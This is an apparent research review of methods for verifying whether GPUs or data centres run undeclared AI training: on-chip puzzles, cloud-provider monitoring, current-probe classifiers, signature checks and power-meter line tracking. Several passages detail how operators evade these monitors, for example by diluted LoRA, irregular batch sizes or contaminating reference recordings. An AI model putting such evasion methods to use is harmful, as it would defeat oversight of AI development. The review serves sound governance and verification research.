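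They tested three kinds of computing puzzle: a search for a suitable hash, as in cryptocurrency mining; a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result; and large matrix multiplications, which use the same circuits as most AI work. On an older T4 GPU, a language model that occupied about 9 gigabytes of memory delayed answers to the hash puzzle more than one that occupied 2 gigabytes. Larger models also delayed answers to the matrix puzzle more on an H100.

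A fourth test checks the GPU's memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. At unpredictable times, it sends a new random number, which the GPU must combine with the stored data to produce an answer. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. In the experiment, this delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds. A model with 72 billion parameters was too large to fit beside the data, so the verifier could detect it from the delay.

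Rahman and Tajdari describe this work as a way to detect training, but all the AI models in the experiments were running inference. The tests can indicate that a GPU is busy or that something else is occupying its memory, but nobody has shown that they can tell training from inference. Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds for raising an alarm, so they give no detection or false-alarm rates.

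The computing puzzles use extra power and slow down legitimate work. The memory test does little of either, but it reserves most of the GPU's memory, so it seems better suited to checking GPUs that an operator has declared idle than those in permitted use.

The method identifies the model of GPU but not the individual card, so an operator could have another GPU of the same model answer the puzzles. This would gain the operator little in the memory test if the verifier gives each GPU its own 60 gigabytes of data, because hiding one GPU would then tie up most of the memory of another.

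### Cloud providers as monitors

A cloud provider checking its own customers can usually trust the readings. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that providers help governments enforce AI rules, much as banks help detect money laundering. As part of this, they would work out whether a large customer is training a model or running one.

Providers already hold much of the necessary data. Their billing records, which are hard for customers to falsify, show how many AI chips a customer rented and for how long. They also monitor power use and network traffic between servers to keep their equipment working. Some record how busy each chip and its memory are. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and found that they often already collected such data to understand and improve their services.

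Under the proposal, a provider would first identify the hardware packages large enough to train one of the most advanced models. It would record known workloads on that hardware and use them to set thresholds or train a classifier. It would then verify the identity of each customer renting such a package, ask what they intend to run, and compare the answer with the data. If the result was uncertain, the provider would investigate further.

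Checking only the largest customers also makes false alarms easier to handle. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need tens of thousands of H100s for about three months, and few customers rent that many. Suppose 40 do, and two of them are training without declaring it. If Rahman and Tajdari's error rates held at this scale, checking each customer once would produce about two correct flags and one false one. A provider could investigate three customers much more easily than a regulator could investigate 400 GPUs.

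The privacy argument is that the provider would not need to look at the customer's code, data or model. Heim and colleagues reject routine access to these. Providers generally allow themselves such access only with permission, for maintenance or under a legal order. The provider could also keep the monitoring data to itself and contact the government only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

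Some privacy concerns remain. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that detailed readings from a chip could reveal something about the customer's data. Privacy law may also prevent a provider from reusing personal data collected for another purpose. International customers add another difficulty, since the European Court of Justice has struck down two arrangements for transferring personal data from the European Union to the United States.

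Heim and colleagues also doubted that the classifiers available in 2024 were accurate enough. The best result they cited from the MIT Supercloud data was 95% accuracy in distinguishing ten model designs. They thought even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Most studies had used workloads the researchers ran themselves on a few kinds of hardware, so the results might not carry over to a commercial cloud. A classifier would also need regular updates as training methods and chips changed.

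A customer might disguise its work, or split a run among several providers so that none sees its full size. Some customers rent "bare-metal" servers, on which they control all the software. This makes it harder for the provider to read the chips' sensors, though it still has its billing records and can monitor the network. AI developers could also move to countries with weaker rules, so Heim and colleagues consider international cooperation essential.

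The proposal is weakest for AI companies that own their data centres or have close financial ties to a provider. Many leading developers were in this position in 2024. Heim and colleagues warn that such companies would have a strong incentive to collude with their providers on false reports, and suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections by the regulator.

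## Identifying workloads with a current probe on one GPU

A verifier that suspects an operator of false reporting can measure a GPU's current with its own equipment, such as a Rogowski coil, a long spiral of wire that bends into a loop around a supply cable. A change in the cable's current changes the magnetic field around it, which induces a voltage in the coil. This voltage is proportional to how fast the current is changing, so a circuit adds it up over time to recover the current. An inspector can close the loop around a live cable without cutting it. The readings reach the verifier without passing through any chip or software that the operator controls, an advantage that Kimpson and colleagues see in outside sensors generally.

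The coil senses only changes in current and doesn't measure voltage, so it can't measure how many watts a GPU is using. It also misses the power drawn through the card slot, which could be as much as an eighth of the 600-watt maximum NVIDIA specifies for the H200 NVL, the plug-in card in both main studies below. But the coil responds quickly enough to show the stages within a single training step, while on-chip sensors are too slow to show them.

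### Seventeen models and 25 other tasks

Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether the current alone could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised workloads. Of these, 680 came from 17 families of open language model with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model ran inference and three forms of training: full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter; LoRA; and gradient accumulation, which processes several batches before each update. The other 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI tasks, including sorting, copying memory and sitting idle. Most were single operations rather than complete programs such as a physics simulation or a cryptocurrency miner.

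The classifier is a two-stage random forest that first determines whether the workload is AI and, if so, whether it is training. Of its 30 input features, 22 describe how the variation in current is distributed across frequencies. The other eight describe how the strength of the ripple changes over time, such as how regularly it repeats. None depends on the absolute size of the current, so the classifier can't distinguish workloads by how much current they draw.

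The classifier was 97% accurate on model families that were not in its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing "training". Its average F1 score across the three classes was 0.955. Gargiulo and Kulp also discarded some of their ten million readings a second to see how many they needed. Accuracy stayed between 92% and 97%, even at 38,000 readings a second, so a verifier could use a much slower recorder.

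The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, which inference lacks. During the update, the ripple in the current is weaker than during the forward and backward passes, and its frequencies change, most noticeably below 200 cycles a second.

Gargiulo and Kulp shortened the gradient accumulation cycle where necessary so that every five-second training recording contained at least one complete update. A step in a large training run can last tens of seconds, so many five-second windows would contain no update. A continuous monitor would eventually record an update, but the 97% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would recognise windows without one.

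The inference recordings were also narrower than real use. They included only prompt processing, in batches the same size as in training, and no token generation. This made inference harder to distinguish from training in one respect, because both included the same forward pass. But a public chatbot also generates answers, and the study did not test whether the classifier would recognise that as inference.

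### Disguising the computation

To disguise a workload, an operator who can't alter the probe's readings has to alter the computation. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four kinds of disguise on all 17 model families, producing another 680 recordings. They then "hardened" the classifier by adding disguised recordings to its training data. To simulate an operator using a disguise the classifier hadn't seen, they trained it on three disguises and tested it on the fourth. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals for the detection rate.

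| Kind of disguise | Before hardening | After hardening on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimiser update | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |

Diluted LoRA, the last disguise in the table, was also the type that Rahman and Tajdari found hardest to detect from on-chip readings. LoRA trains few parameters, so its optimiser update is short. In the diluted version, the update took up only about 1% of each five-second recording, or 50 milliseconds. The forest's 30 numbers describe the whole recording, so such a brief event hardly changes them.

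Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the update directly. It measures the depth of the deepest dip in the ripple,

*D* = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of ripple strength) / (median ripple strength).

If the ripple falls to 32% of its usual strength, *D* is 0.68, a typical value for diluted LoRA. The rule changes a label from inference to training if *D* is above a threshold and more than half of the signal during the dip lies below 10 kHz. The frequency condition keeps idle moments from being counted as updates, since an idle GPU's ripple is mostly at higher frequencies.

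With the rule, detection of diluted LoRA rose to 90–100% before hardening and 98–100% after it. These figures are weaker evidence about unfamiliar disguises than those in the table, because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule specifically for diluted LoRA. They did not test whether an operator who knew about the rule could defeat it.

The rule also causes false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp set its threshold as low as they could without mislabelling any of their honest inference or non-AI recordings. When they chose the threshold using only some of those recordings and tested it on the rest, the rule raised the hardened classifier's false-alarm rate by 2.5 percentage points. An hour contains 720 five-second windows, so that increase would add about 18 false flags an hour for every GPU doing permitted work.

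All four disguises slowed training. Gargiulo and Kulp measured how many tokens of real training data each disguised run processed per second, relative to undisguised full fine-tuning of the same model. Across the four models they reported, diluted LoRA reduced this rate by 34 to 69%, and the other disguises reduced it by 28 to 56%. To process the same amount of data, an operator would need about 1.4 times as many GPU-hours at a 28% reduction and 3.3 times as many at 69%. For someone who only wanted to run LoRA, the slowdown from diluted LoRA is larger than these figures show, because undisguised LoRA is faster than full fine-tuning.

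In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart speculated that an operator might make training look like inference by slowing it down by 20%, a loss they thought a state could tolerate. Most of Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by more than that and gave almost no protection against the hardened classifier. However, they tried only four fairly simple disguises, and a well-funded operator might find one that slows training less.

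### Learning only the permitted work

Diluted LoRA shows that classifiers trained on examples of forbidden work may miss a disguise that is absent from those examples. Scher and Thiergart proposed learning the permitted work instead. An inspector would read the operator's code while measuring the power draw of approved inference on the operator's own chips. Afterwards, the inspector would only need to check that the power draw stayed close to those recordings, and would read the code again if the operator changed its workloads.

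This kind of test, called a signature check, should be harder to evade because the operator has to make training resemble the particular programs it declared, not just look unlike training. But the verifier must have recordings of everything the operator is allowed to run.

Kimpson ran what he believes to be the first test of a signature check using an outside sensor. He put a Rogowski coil on the supply to an H200 NVL and recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. The declared work was idling, reading prompts and generating tokens, all with a small language model of 168 million parameters. He also recorded undisguised training and five kinds of disguised training, which alternated with inference, ran beside it on the same GPU, had irregular timing, included padding, or ran under a lower power limit.

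Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 numbers adapted from Gargiulo and Kulp's. He then fitted an isolation forest to 680 windows of declared work. Each of its 500 trees takes a sample of windows, picks one of the 25 numbers at random and splits the sample at a random value. It keeps splitting the resulting groups in the same way. A window that differs from the rest tends to end up alone after a few cuts, while one in the middle of a crowd takes many more. The score for a window is

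*s* = 2<sup>−*h*/*c*</sup>,

where *h* is the average number of cuts needed to isolate it and *c* is the number expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 with Kimpson's settings. A window that takes the expected number of cuts scores 0.5, and stranger windows score closer to 1.

The forest gives each window a score, and a threshold determines which scores count as suspicious. Kimpson set the threshold using 340 windows of declared work from a separate day, half idle and half generating tokens. He chose 0.629, the score that only 5% of those windows exceeded, which corresponds to just under seven cuts. An alarm begins when at least three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

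The forest was fitted without any examples of training workloads, but Gargiulo and Kulp had chosen the original 30 numbers because those numbers help distinguish training from inference. A verifier who knew nothing about the forbidden work might have measured less useful properties of the current.

### Hidden training in a day of declared work

The signature check flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, whether or not Kimpson had disguised the training. He measured this on the recordings he had used to develop the method, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic.

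Kimpson kept a separate day of recordings to test continuous monitoring. These contained 188 complete episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them. In 47 cases an alarm was already active when the episode began, and Kimpson counted these as detections because the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes. In the other 141, the median delay between the first training step and the alarm was 3 seconds.

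The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. The monitor raised no false alarms while the GPU generated tokens, but with so little data the true rate during generation could be as high as 6.3 an hour. The test day included no declared prompt reading. Even at one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, inspectors at a site with 10,000 GPUs would have about 1,100 to investigate each hour.

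The gap between permitted and forbidden work was also small. Training windows scored between 0.66 and 0.71, or about five or six cuts, compared with almost seven at the threshold. The closest disguise split the GPU evenly between training and inference. Its lowest-scoring window was only 0.017 above the top of the threshold's 95% confidence interval, so a modest change in either the declared work or the disguise could erase the gap.

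Kimpson also trained a classifier like Gargiulo and Kulp's on recordings from the same GPU, including examples of training. It also found all 188 episodes, but raised three false alarms in the half-hour of token generation. For each kind of disguise, he tested a version trained without examples of that kind, and it did nearly as well as the signature check. Its weakest result was 76% on one run with irregular timing. So when a verifier can collect labelled examples on the monitored GPU, the signature check has little advantage in detection rate.

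The classifier was much less predictable when trained on other recordings. Kimpson trained two forests on Gargiulo and Kulp's published data and applied them to his own. The hardened forest caught all the runs that shared the GPU with inference, but labelled every window of declared prompt reading as training. The unhardened forest mislabelled only 2.4% of the prompt-reading windows, but missed the evenly shared run completely. Prompt reading was the only kind of inference in Gargiulo and Kulp's data, though their models were at least 20 times larger than Kimpson's. Some of the errors may come from differences between the two recording systems, since Kimpson's version of the classifier reached only 91% accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's data.

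An alarm from the classifier means that the work looks like training, while an alarm from the signature check means only that the work doesn't look like what was declared. When Kimpson ran non-AI tasks that were not on the declared list, the signature check was in alarm 99.8% of the time and the classifier raised no alarms. Kimpson compares the signature check's alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which lead to an investigation but don't prove a violation. The operator might have made a mistake or needed to run something unplanned.

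### Incomplete and contaminated references

The recordings of permitted work are called the reference. Kimpson's method uses some of them to build the forest and others to set the threshold. He introduced faults into each part of the reference to see whether the verifier would notice. Some faults caused loud failures, in which the monitor raised alarms on declared work. Others caused silent failures, in which the monitor missed hidden training but otherwise seemed to work normally.

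The table gives results for training that shared the GPU evenly with inference and for undisguised training that the verifier might run as a test.

| Reference recordings | Shared training flagged | Alarms on declared work | Ordinary training flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | One in 8.8 hours | 100% |
| Token generation only | 100% | On for 99.97% of idle time | – |
| Idle time in the threshold recordings but not the forest | 0% | None | 0.17% |
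| Training added to the threshold recordings (5%) | 0% | None | At least 99.66% |

A reference that contains only token generation causes obvious false alarms when the GPU is idle, because an idle GPU looks very different from one generating tokens. These alarms are useless for finding training, but inspectors at least know that something is wrong.

Adding idle time to the threshold recordings stops the alarms, but it also stops the monitor from detecting training. The forest still gives idle windows high anomaly scores, so the threshold has to rise from 0.569 to 0.786 to let most of them pass. Training also passes at that threshold, and the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes. This could happen without any cheating if inspectors used different sets of declared work for the two parts of the reference.

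An operator could cause a similar failure on purpose by running training while the inspectors set the threshold. Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows of declared work. The threshold is the score that only the top 5% of windows exceed, so this contamination of about 5% was enough to raise it into the range of the training scores.

Contaminating the forest works differently, because the forest learns to treat training as ordinary. When Kimpson added 50 windows of full fine-tuning to the 680 windows of declared work, the monitor flagged no windows of a new full fine-tuning run but still flagged every window of LoRA. Hiding the evenly shared run this way was much harder and typically succeeded only when training made up about 60% of the windows.

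A verifier can look for silent failures by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. This test would immediately expose the fault with idle time, because the monitor flagged almost none of the known training. It should also expose a forest contaminated with full fine-tuning, as long as the test uses full fine-tuning. But it would not expose the 18 extra windows in the threshold recordings, because ordinary training still scored high enough to cause an alarm while the evenly shared run went undetected.

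Kimpson therefore recommends testing with samples that resemble declared work as closely as the disguises do. This makes the method somewhat less appealing, because the verifier needs examples of hidden training to test the signature check, even though the check can learn without them. The verifier may again fail to anticipate the operator's best disguise.

The inspectors also need good reference recordings. Kimpson found that a reference from about four minutes of one run flagged 29% of token-generation windows from other days, compared with 11% of those from the rest of the same run. His main reference drew on several days and flagged only 5 of 850 token-generation windows over five days, although some of those windows were in the reference itself. Recording over a longer period helps with drift, but gives the operator more chances to hide training in the reference.

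To prevent this, inspectors would have to know what the GPU was running during every recording. Scher and Thiergart had already warned that inspectors might struggle to confirm that the code they were shown was the code actually running. They suggest having inspectors live on site with limited contact with their own government, so that the operator can show them code with less risk of a leak. Kimpson compares the problem to verifying nuclear warheads, where inspectors can compare each warhead with a template but must first establish that the template is a real warhead.

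### From one card to a data centre

Both studies used H200 NVL cards from the same company, Amodo Design, which offers GPUs fitted with sensors for security research, so their results are weak evidence about other GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari's success across nine models is encouraging, but their classifier used different measurements. The H200 also comes as an SXM module, which NVIDIA rates at up to 700 watts. SXM modules sit on a shared circuit board and do not have their own supply cables, so a verifier would have to put the probe somewhere else. Many large training clusters use SXM modules.

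Neither study trained a model across several GPUs. In a large run, the pauses while GPUs exchange results could make training easier to recognise, but the operator could also divide the work so that each GPU does something less distinctive. Kimpson's model was also tiny by current standards, and his three declared workloads were far fewer than a company serving many models to many users would have. Every new model or major software change could require another visit from the inspectors.

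Both studies tested fixed disguises, whereas a state could record its own GPUs, build a copy of the detector and adjust its training until the copy no longer flagged it. Kimpson also left out diluted LoRA, the disguise that was hardest for the earlier classifiers to detect, so his figure of at least 99.9% does not show that a signature check would catch it.

Finally, someone has to install and protect a probe on every card. The probes need not be expensive. A funding proposal on the website Manifund, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, budgets $150 for a Rogowski coil, so coils for 10,000 GPUs would cost about $1.5 million. Recording equipment would add to this cost. At Kimpson's sampling rate, with two bytes per reading, it would have to save about 35 gigabytes a day for each GPU, or 345 terabytes for all 10,000, unless it analysed the readings on the spot.

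A regulator would likely find it harder to get access to the GPUs than to get the coils. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would probably need to monitor the hardware continuously on site. Metering the whole building's supply would avoid work on individual GPUs, but the regulator would then have to detect training from the combined power draw of thousands of them.

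## Detecting training at a data centre's electricity meter

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether one meter on a building's electricity supply could reveal a large training run. They had no recordings from a real facility, so all their detection rates come from simulated power traces. Their only hardware was an NVIDIA A100, which they used mainly to measure how much some methods of hiding a training run slow it down.

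### The simulated site

The training part of the simulation comes from Ko and Zhu, who developed it to study how AI sites might disturb the grid. Each run has a step rate chosen at random between 0.5 and 1.5 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second). Power is high for 55 to 80% of each step, while the GPUs compute, and falls by about 30% while they exchange results. The length of each step also varies at random by about 10%.

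In Ko and Zhu's simulation, one large run accounts for 90% of the site's AI load, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the rest. They call the 90% figure an educated estimate, and they based the cadence range on reports of grid oscillations near 1 Hz. Their simulated traces resembled published ones, and researchers at Meta and Amazon's cloud business told them that the patterns matched their experience. But they had no facility data to compare the traces with numerically.

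Ko and Zhu left out inference, so Kimpson and colleagues had to model it themselves. Their simulated service draws half of peak power on average. Random fluctuations at all rates between 0.1 and 4 Hz represent token generation in changing batches, and short pulses at random times represent new prompts. They deliberately made the fluctuations large, and treated the whole service as one unit instead of many copies whose fluctuations would partly cancel. Both choices make inference harder to distinguish from training. They also assumed that inference has no steady rhythm, which matters more and has not been checked.

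The comparison case was a simulation of the same site with inference in place of the large training run. The small training jobs remained, so the detector could not succeed just by flagging any sign of training.

They also let the large run's cadence drift. Every step waits for the slowest GPU, so one overheating GPU or congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent for anywhere from tens of seconds to hours. Drift blurs the spectral line. If the cadence varies between 0.9 and 1.0 Hz during a five-minute recording, the signal's energy spreads over about 30 distinguishable frequencies instead of forming one sharp peak.

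### Following a line that moves

Kimpson and colleagues borrowed their detector from passive sonar and searches for gravitational waves, where a signal's frequency can also vary over time. It looks for a spectral line whose frequency changes slowly from one short stretch of the recording to the next.

The program first cuts five minutes of readings into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the previous one by half, and computes a power spectrum for each frame. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 Hz apart, so the search range of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz contains 23 frequency bins.

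Next, the program compares each bin with the typical level in the same frame:

*L* = ln(power in the bin / median power of the frame's bins).

A bin at the median power has an *L* of 0, and a bin at 7.4 times the median has an *L* of 2. Each frame has its own median, so a gradual rise in the site's total load doesn't look like a line.

Finally, the program picks one bin in every frame to form a path. The score of a path over *N* frames is

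*V* = (1/*N*) × (sum of *L* along the path − *λ* × total number of bins moved),

and the detector uses the highest score of any path. Kimpson and colleagues set *λ* to 1, so each move to a neighbouring bin costs one point. The penalty allows the path to follow a drifting line but makes it expensive to jump between unrelated peaks.

The table shows an invented example with four frames and three bins. The first number in each cell is *L*, and the second is the best total for any path ending in that cell.

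| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8750 Hz | 2.5 / 2.5 | 2.0 / 4.5 | 0.3 / 4.8 | 0.1 / 5.0 |
| 0.9375 Hz | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 2.3 | 2.4 / 5.9 | 0.6 / 6.5 |
| 1.0000 Hz | 0.2 / 0.2 | −0.3 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 2.9 | 2.6 / 7.5 |

For the middle bin in frame 3, a path already there has a total of 2.3, while one arriving from the bin above it in the table has 4.5 minus 1 for the move, or 3.5. The program keeps the higher total and adds 2.4 to get 5.9. The best total in the last frame is 7.5, so *V* is 7.5/4, or about 1.9. The path with that total moved up one bin twice. A path that stayed at 0.875 Hz would score only 1.2.

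The program finds the best path by dynamic programming. It keeps only the best path into each bin, because any longer path through that bin would do better by starting with that one. A five-minute recording has about 10<sup>49</sup> possible paths, but the program needs fewer than 20,000 comparisons to find the best.

An inference trace also has a best path, but its peaks appear at scattered frequencies, so the path's score is low after subtracting the penalties for changing frequency. One simulated inference trace scored 0.73. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.91, a score that 1% of traces without the large run exceeded.

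### Detection rates and the meter required

The table compares the line tracker with a simpler test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency. Both have a 1% false-alarm rate, and the operator does not try to hide the training.

| Typical drift in cadence | Line tracker | Fixed-frequency test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |
| 1.5 Hz | 96% | – |

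A second fixed-frequency test never detected more than 3% of runs. It works only if the cycle stays in phase for the full five minutes, and ordinary variation in step length prevents that.

Kimpson and colleagues also built a benchmark detector that was given the average spectrum of each kind of trace, which a real verifier would not have, and it detected every run. The line tracker is therefore close to the best possible on these traces, but the result also shows that training and inference are easy to tell apart in the simulation. If real inference is more rhythmic than simulated inference, the rates could be much worse. The threshold also depends on very few traces, since a 1% false-alarm rate allows only two of the 200 comparison traces to exceed it.

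The meter must take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. It fell to 32% with one-second averages, however often the meter took readings.

Two readings a second are enough only because of aliasing, which makes a 1.3 Hz cadence appear as a false line at 0.7 Hz that the tracker can follow just as well. Some meters filter out fast changes to prevent aliasing, and these would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range. Equipment between the GPUs and the meter can also reduce detection, which fell to between 45 and 63% when Kimpson and colleagues simulated equipment that removed at least 90% of the swing around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz.

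Many grid operators already have fast enough instruments, called phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current, typically 30 or 60 times a second. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) rates them highly effective for oscillations between 0.1 and 2 Hz, but less reliable for faster ones. In October 2024, a unit at a Texas cryptocurrency mine showed a 25-megawatt swing at 7.5 Hz, but a faster recorder showed that the real swing was 50 megawatts at about 23 Hz. An oscillation close to 30 Hz could likewise appear as a false line in the tracker's search range, though the unit's filters would weaken it.

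### Eight kinds of disguise

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated an operator who knows how the detector works and tries to hide the training run. Some of the disguises disturb the timing of the steps by adding irregular pauses, making the cadence wander or letting the steps slip. Another varies the amount of work in each step. The rest move the cadence within the search range, soften the changes between high and low power, fill in the low-power phase, or mix the run with other jobs.

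The fixed-frequency tests did badly against seven of the eight disguises, missing up to 88% of five-minute windows. The line tracker detected at least 95% of windows in 43 of the 46 settings that Kimpson and colleagues tried.

Irregular pauses hid at most 24% of windows from the tracker, and at that setting training took 2.6 times as long on the A100. A more extreme setting hid only 12% of windows and made training take almost five times as long. Kimpson and colleagues measured the slowdown for only four of the disguises, but the tracker detected every run that used the other four.

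The mixing result is less reassuring than it looks, because as the large run's share of the power fell, the simulation reassigned that power to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which have their own rhythms. In a separate test, classifiers detected every run when unrelated work made up half the load. Neither test shows whether a meter would reveal a training run that used a tenth of the power at a site otherwise running inference.

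Making the amount of work per step extremely irregular was the only disguise that worked well. It hid 55% of windows without slowing the GPU's data processing, while milder irregularity hid at most 5%. The simulation left out storage that flattens the load completely and training without a shared cadence, either of which could remove the line altogether.

### What irregular work costs

Varying the work per step keeps the GPU busy but makes training less efficient. Each step ends with one update to the model. An update based on more data is more accurate, but the benefit diminishes. Kimpson and colleagues use a formula in which an update from *B* small batches of data makes

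*B* / (*B* + *B*<sub>noise</sub>)

of the progress of an update from unlimited data. *B*<sub>noise</sub>, the noise scale, depends on how much the gradient differs from batch to batch. In their test it was about 14. An update from 8 batches therefore makes 36% of the maximum progress, and one from 64 batches makes 82%. Eight times as much data gives only 2.3 times as much progress.

In a test that trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens, the version of the disguise that hid 55% of windows needed 267% more computation than an honest run to reach the same result. The formula had predicted 163%. A second version, which kept the average amount of work per step unchanged, hid 73% of windows and needed 93% more computation. Retuning the training settings for both the honest and disguised runs reduced this to 81%.

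These overheads are well above the 20% slowdown that Scher and Thiergart thought a state could tolerate. But results from a model this small are weak evidence about a frontier run. For the first version, the formula predicts an overhead of 184% with a noise scale of 8 but 53% with a noise scale of 128, so the disguise would add less overhead to a run whose normal batches are small relative to its noise scale. Kimpson and colleagues also tried only a limited range of irregular schedules, and an operator might find a more efficient one.

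The verifier could also improve its detection. Replacing the score of the single best path with a sum over all paths raised detection of the first version from 45% to 61%, and of the second from 28% to 36%.

### Watching for a whole day

At a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window, an innocent site would set off about three false alarms a day. If the day's 288 windows were independent, a verifier that treated every alarm as a violation would accuse 94% of innocent operators on the first day. Large training runs last for weeks, so the verifier can look at many windows before deciding.

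One solution is to count alarms. Three alarms in a day would be normal at an innocent site, whereas even the harder disguise would typically cause dozens. But the verifier must decide in advance when to stop counting. If it checks the count after every window and stops as soon as the number looks suspicious, an innocent site has many chances to fail by bad luck.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a sequential test, which allows the verifier to check the result after every window. For each window, they calculated *p*, the share of 5,000 simulated windows without the large run that scored at least as high. They turned this into a factor,

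*e* = 1 / (2√*p*),

and multiplied the factors from successive windows. A window in the top 1% has a factor of 5, one at the top quarter has a factor of 1, and one in the middle has a factor of 0.71. The test raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. Five top-1% windows in a row would be enough, since their product is 3,125.

The product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets everything on each window. At a site without a large run, *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of *e* over that range is 1, so the bets are fair. A gambler making fair bets has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of ever turning one dollar into 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days without the large run, the test raised three false alarms, consistent with that limit.

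Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 day-long runs for each version of the irregular-work disguise. The test caught these shares:

| Time observed | First version (267% more computation) | Second version (93% more) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

Watching for longer would catch few of the remaining 13%. In 25 of the 200 runs, the product did not grow on average, so this test would be unlikely ever to flag those runs.

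The 13% escape rate is also an average over randomly chosen cadences. Runs were hard to detect in only about two-fifths of the cadence range, so if all the escapes were in that part, about a third of the runs there escaped. An operator who knows the detector could choose those cadences and have a much better than 13% chance of escaping.

### Innocent loads with a similar rhythm

The one-in-1,000 limit assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent. A site whose power draw has a steady rhythm unrelated to training would break this assumption, because nearly every window would score highly and the product of the scores would soon exceed 1,000.

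Kimpson and colleagues tested five simulated loads that resemble training: training that discards its updates, calculating gradients without updating the model, a non-AI program with a similar cycle, a power controller that switches up and down, and inference with requests arriving in regular waves. They used three classifiers that considered more features of the trace than the line tracker does. Each labelled all five loads as training at least 97% of the time. A better classifier would not help if a load that isn't training produces the same trace as a training run.

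Some of these loads are realistic. The A100's own power management produced a measurable rhythm between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the card's workload varied. This should matter less at a large site, because the controllers on different cards are not synchronised. Synchronised batches of inference requests, like those Wang and colleagues recorded, may be a bigger concern.

Gravitational-wave researchers deal with this problem by keeping a list of the frequencies their own equipment produces. A verifier could do the same for each site, but it would need access to the equipment, and an operator who knew the list could move a training run to one of the excluded frequencies. Sites permitted to run small training jobs would also produce genuine training lines. The verifier would then have to estimate the size of the run, and Kimpson and colleagues found in separate work that power gives only a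 loose limit on the amount of computation.

*Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) examines a year of measurements from a 100-megawatt data centre in the territory of Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia. In July 2025, the utility noticed swings of 10 to 15 megawatts on a transmission line after a nearby line went out of service. The data centre was causing the swings, although they looked like a sign of an unstable grid. Phasor measurements showed that it had been producing the same 0.4 Hz rhythm before the outage, which had only concentrated the rhythm on one line.

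The rhythm also changed during the year. It was 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 and never returned to that frequency. The most common rhythm was 0.2 Hz, which drifted continuously in December 2024 but stayed fixed in 2025. Each pattern lasted at least several days.

The 0.7 and 0.4 Hz rhythms fall inside the tracker's search range, so a verifier might well have received alarms from this site for days at a time. But Mishra and colleagues used only power measurements and did not identify the workload, so we cannot tell whether those alarms would have been correct.

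The 0.2 Hz rhythm is below the search range, and the rhythms of many training runs may be too, since Chatterjee and colleagues put the usual rhythm of AI training at 0.1 to 1 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues note that a verifier can extend the range downwards by using longer frames. A 16-second frame contains about five cycles at 0.3 Hz. A frame would have to last 48 seconds to contain as many at 0.1 Hz, which would leave 11 frames in a five-minute window instead of 36.

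### Measurements that would test the model

A proper test would need both power readings from a building's supply and a reliable log of the jobs running inside. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) explains that GPU activity logs don't show how the power equipment changed the load on its way to the grid, and that readings at the grid connection often don't show what caused the load. Cheerla found that almost all simulation studies of workload-driven oscillations use load profiles that are artificial or derived from activity logs.

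To find out how much of the power swing reaches the building's meter, researchers would need to record power at the GPUs and at the meter simultaneously during a training run on many GPUs. Testing a single GPU is not enough, because it never has to wait for other GPUs. The A100's power therefore varied by only about 0.4% during each training step, far less than the 30% in the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues plan to run the multi-GPU experiment but do not yet have the hardware.

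The inference model would be easier to check. Wang and colleagues' inference traces are detailed enough for the search range, although they are smoothed, which would weaken some of the variation. Running the tracker on these traces would show whether individual GPUs serving requests produce persistent lines. To learn how the power of thousands of GPUs combines, researchers would need readings from a hall running a busy public service.

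To set the threshold, the verifier would also need recordings of the site without undeclared training. The changing rhythms at the Dominion site suggest that these recordings should cover months. The operator could raise the threshold by secretly training a model during that time, much as Kimpson did when he contaminated the reference recordings for his signature check.

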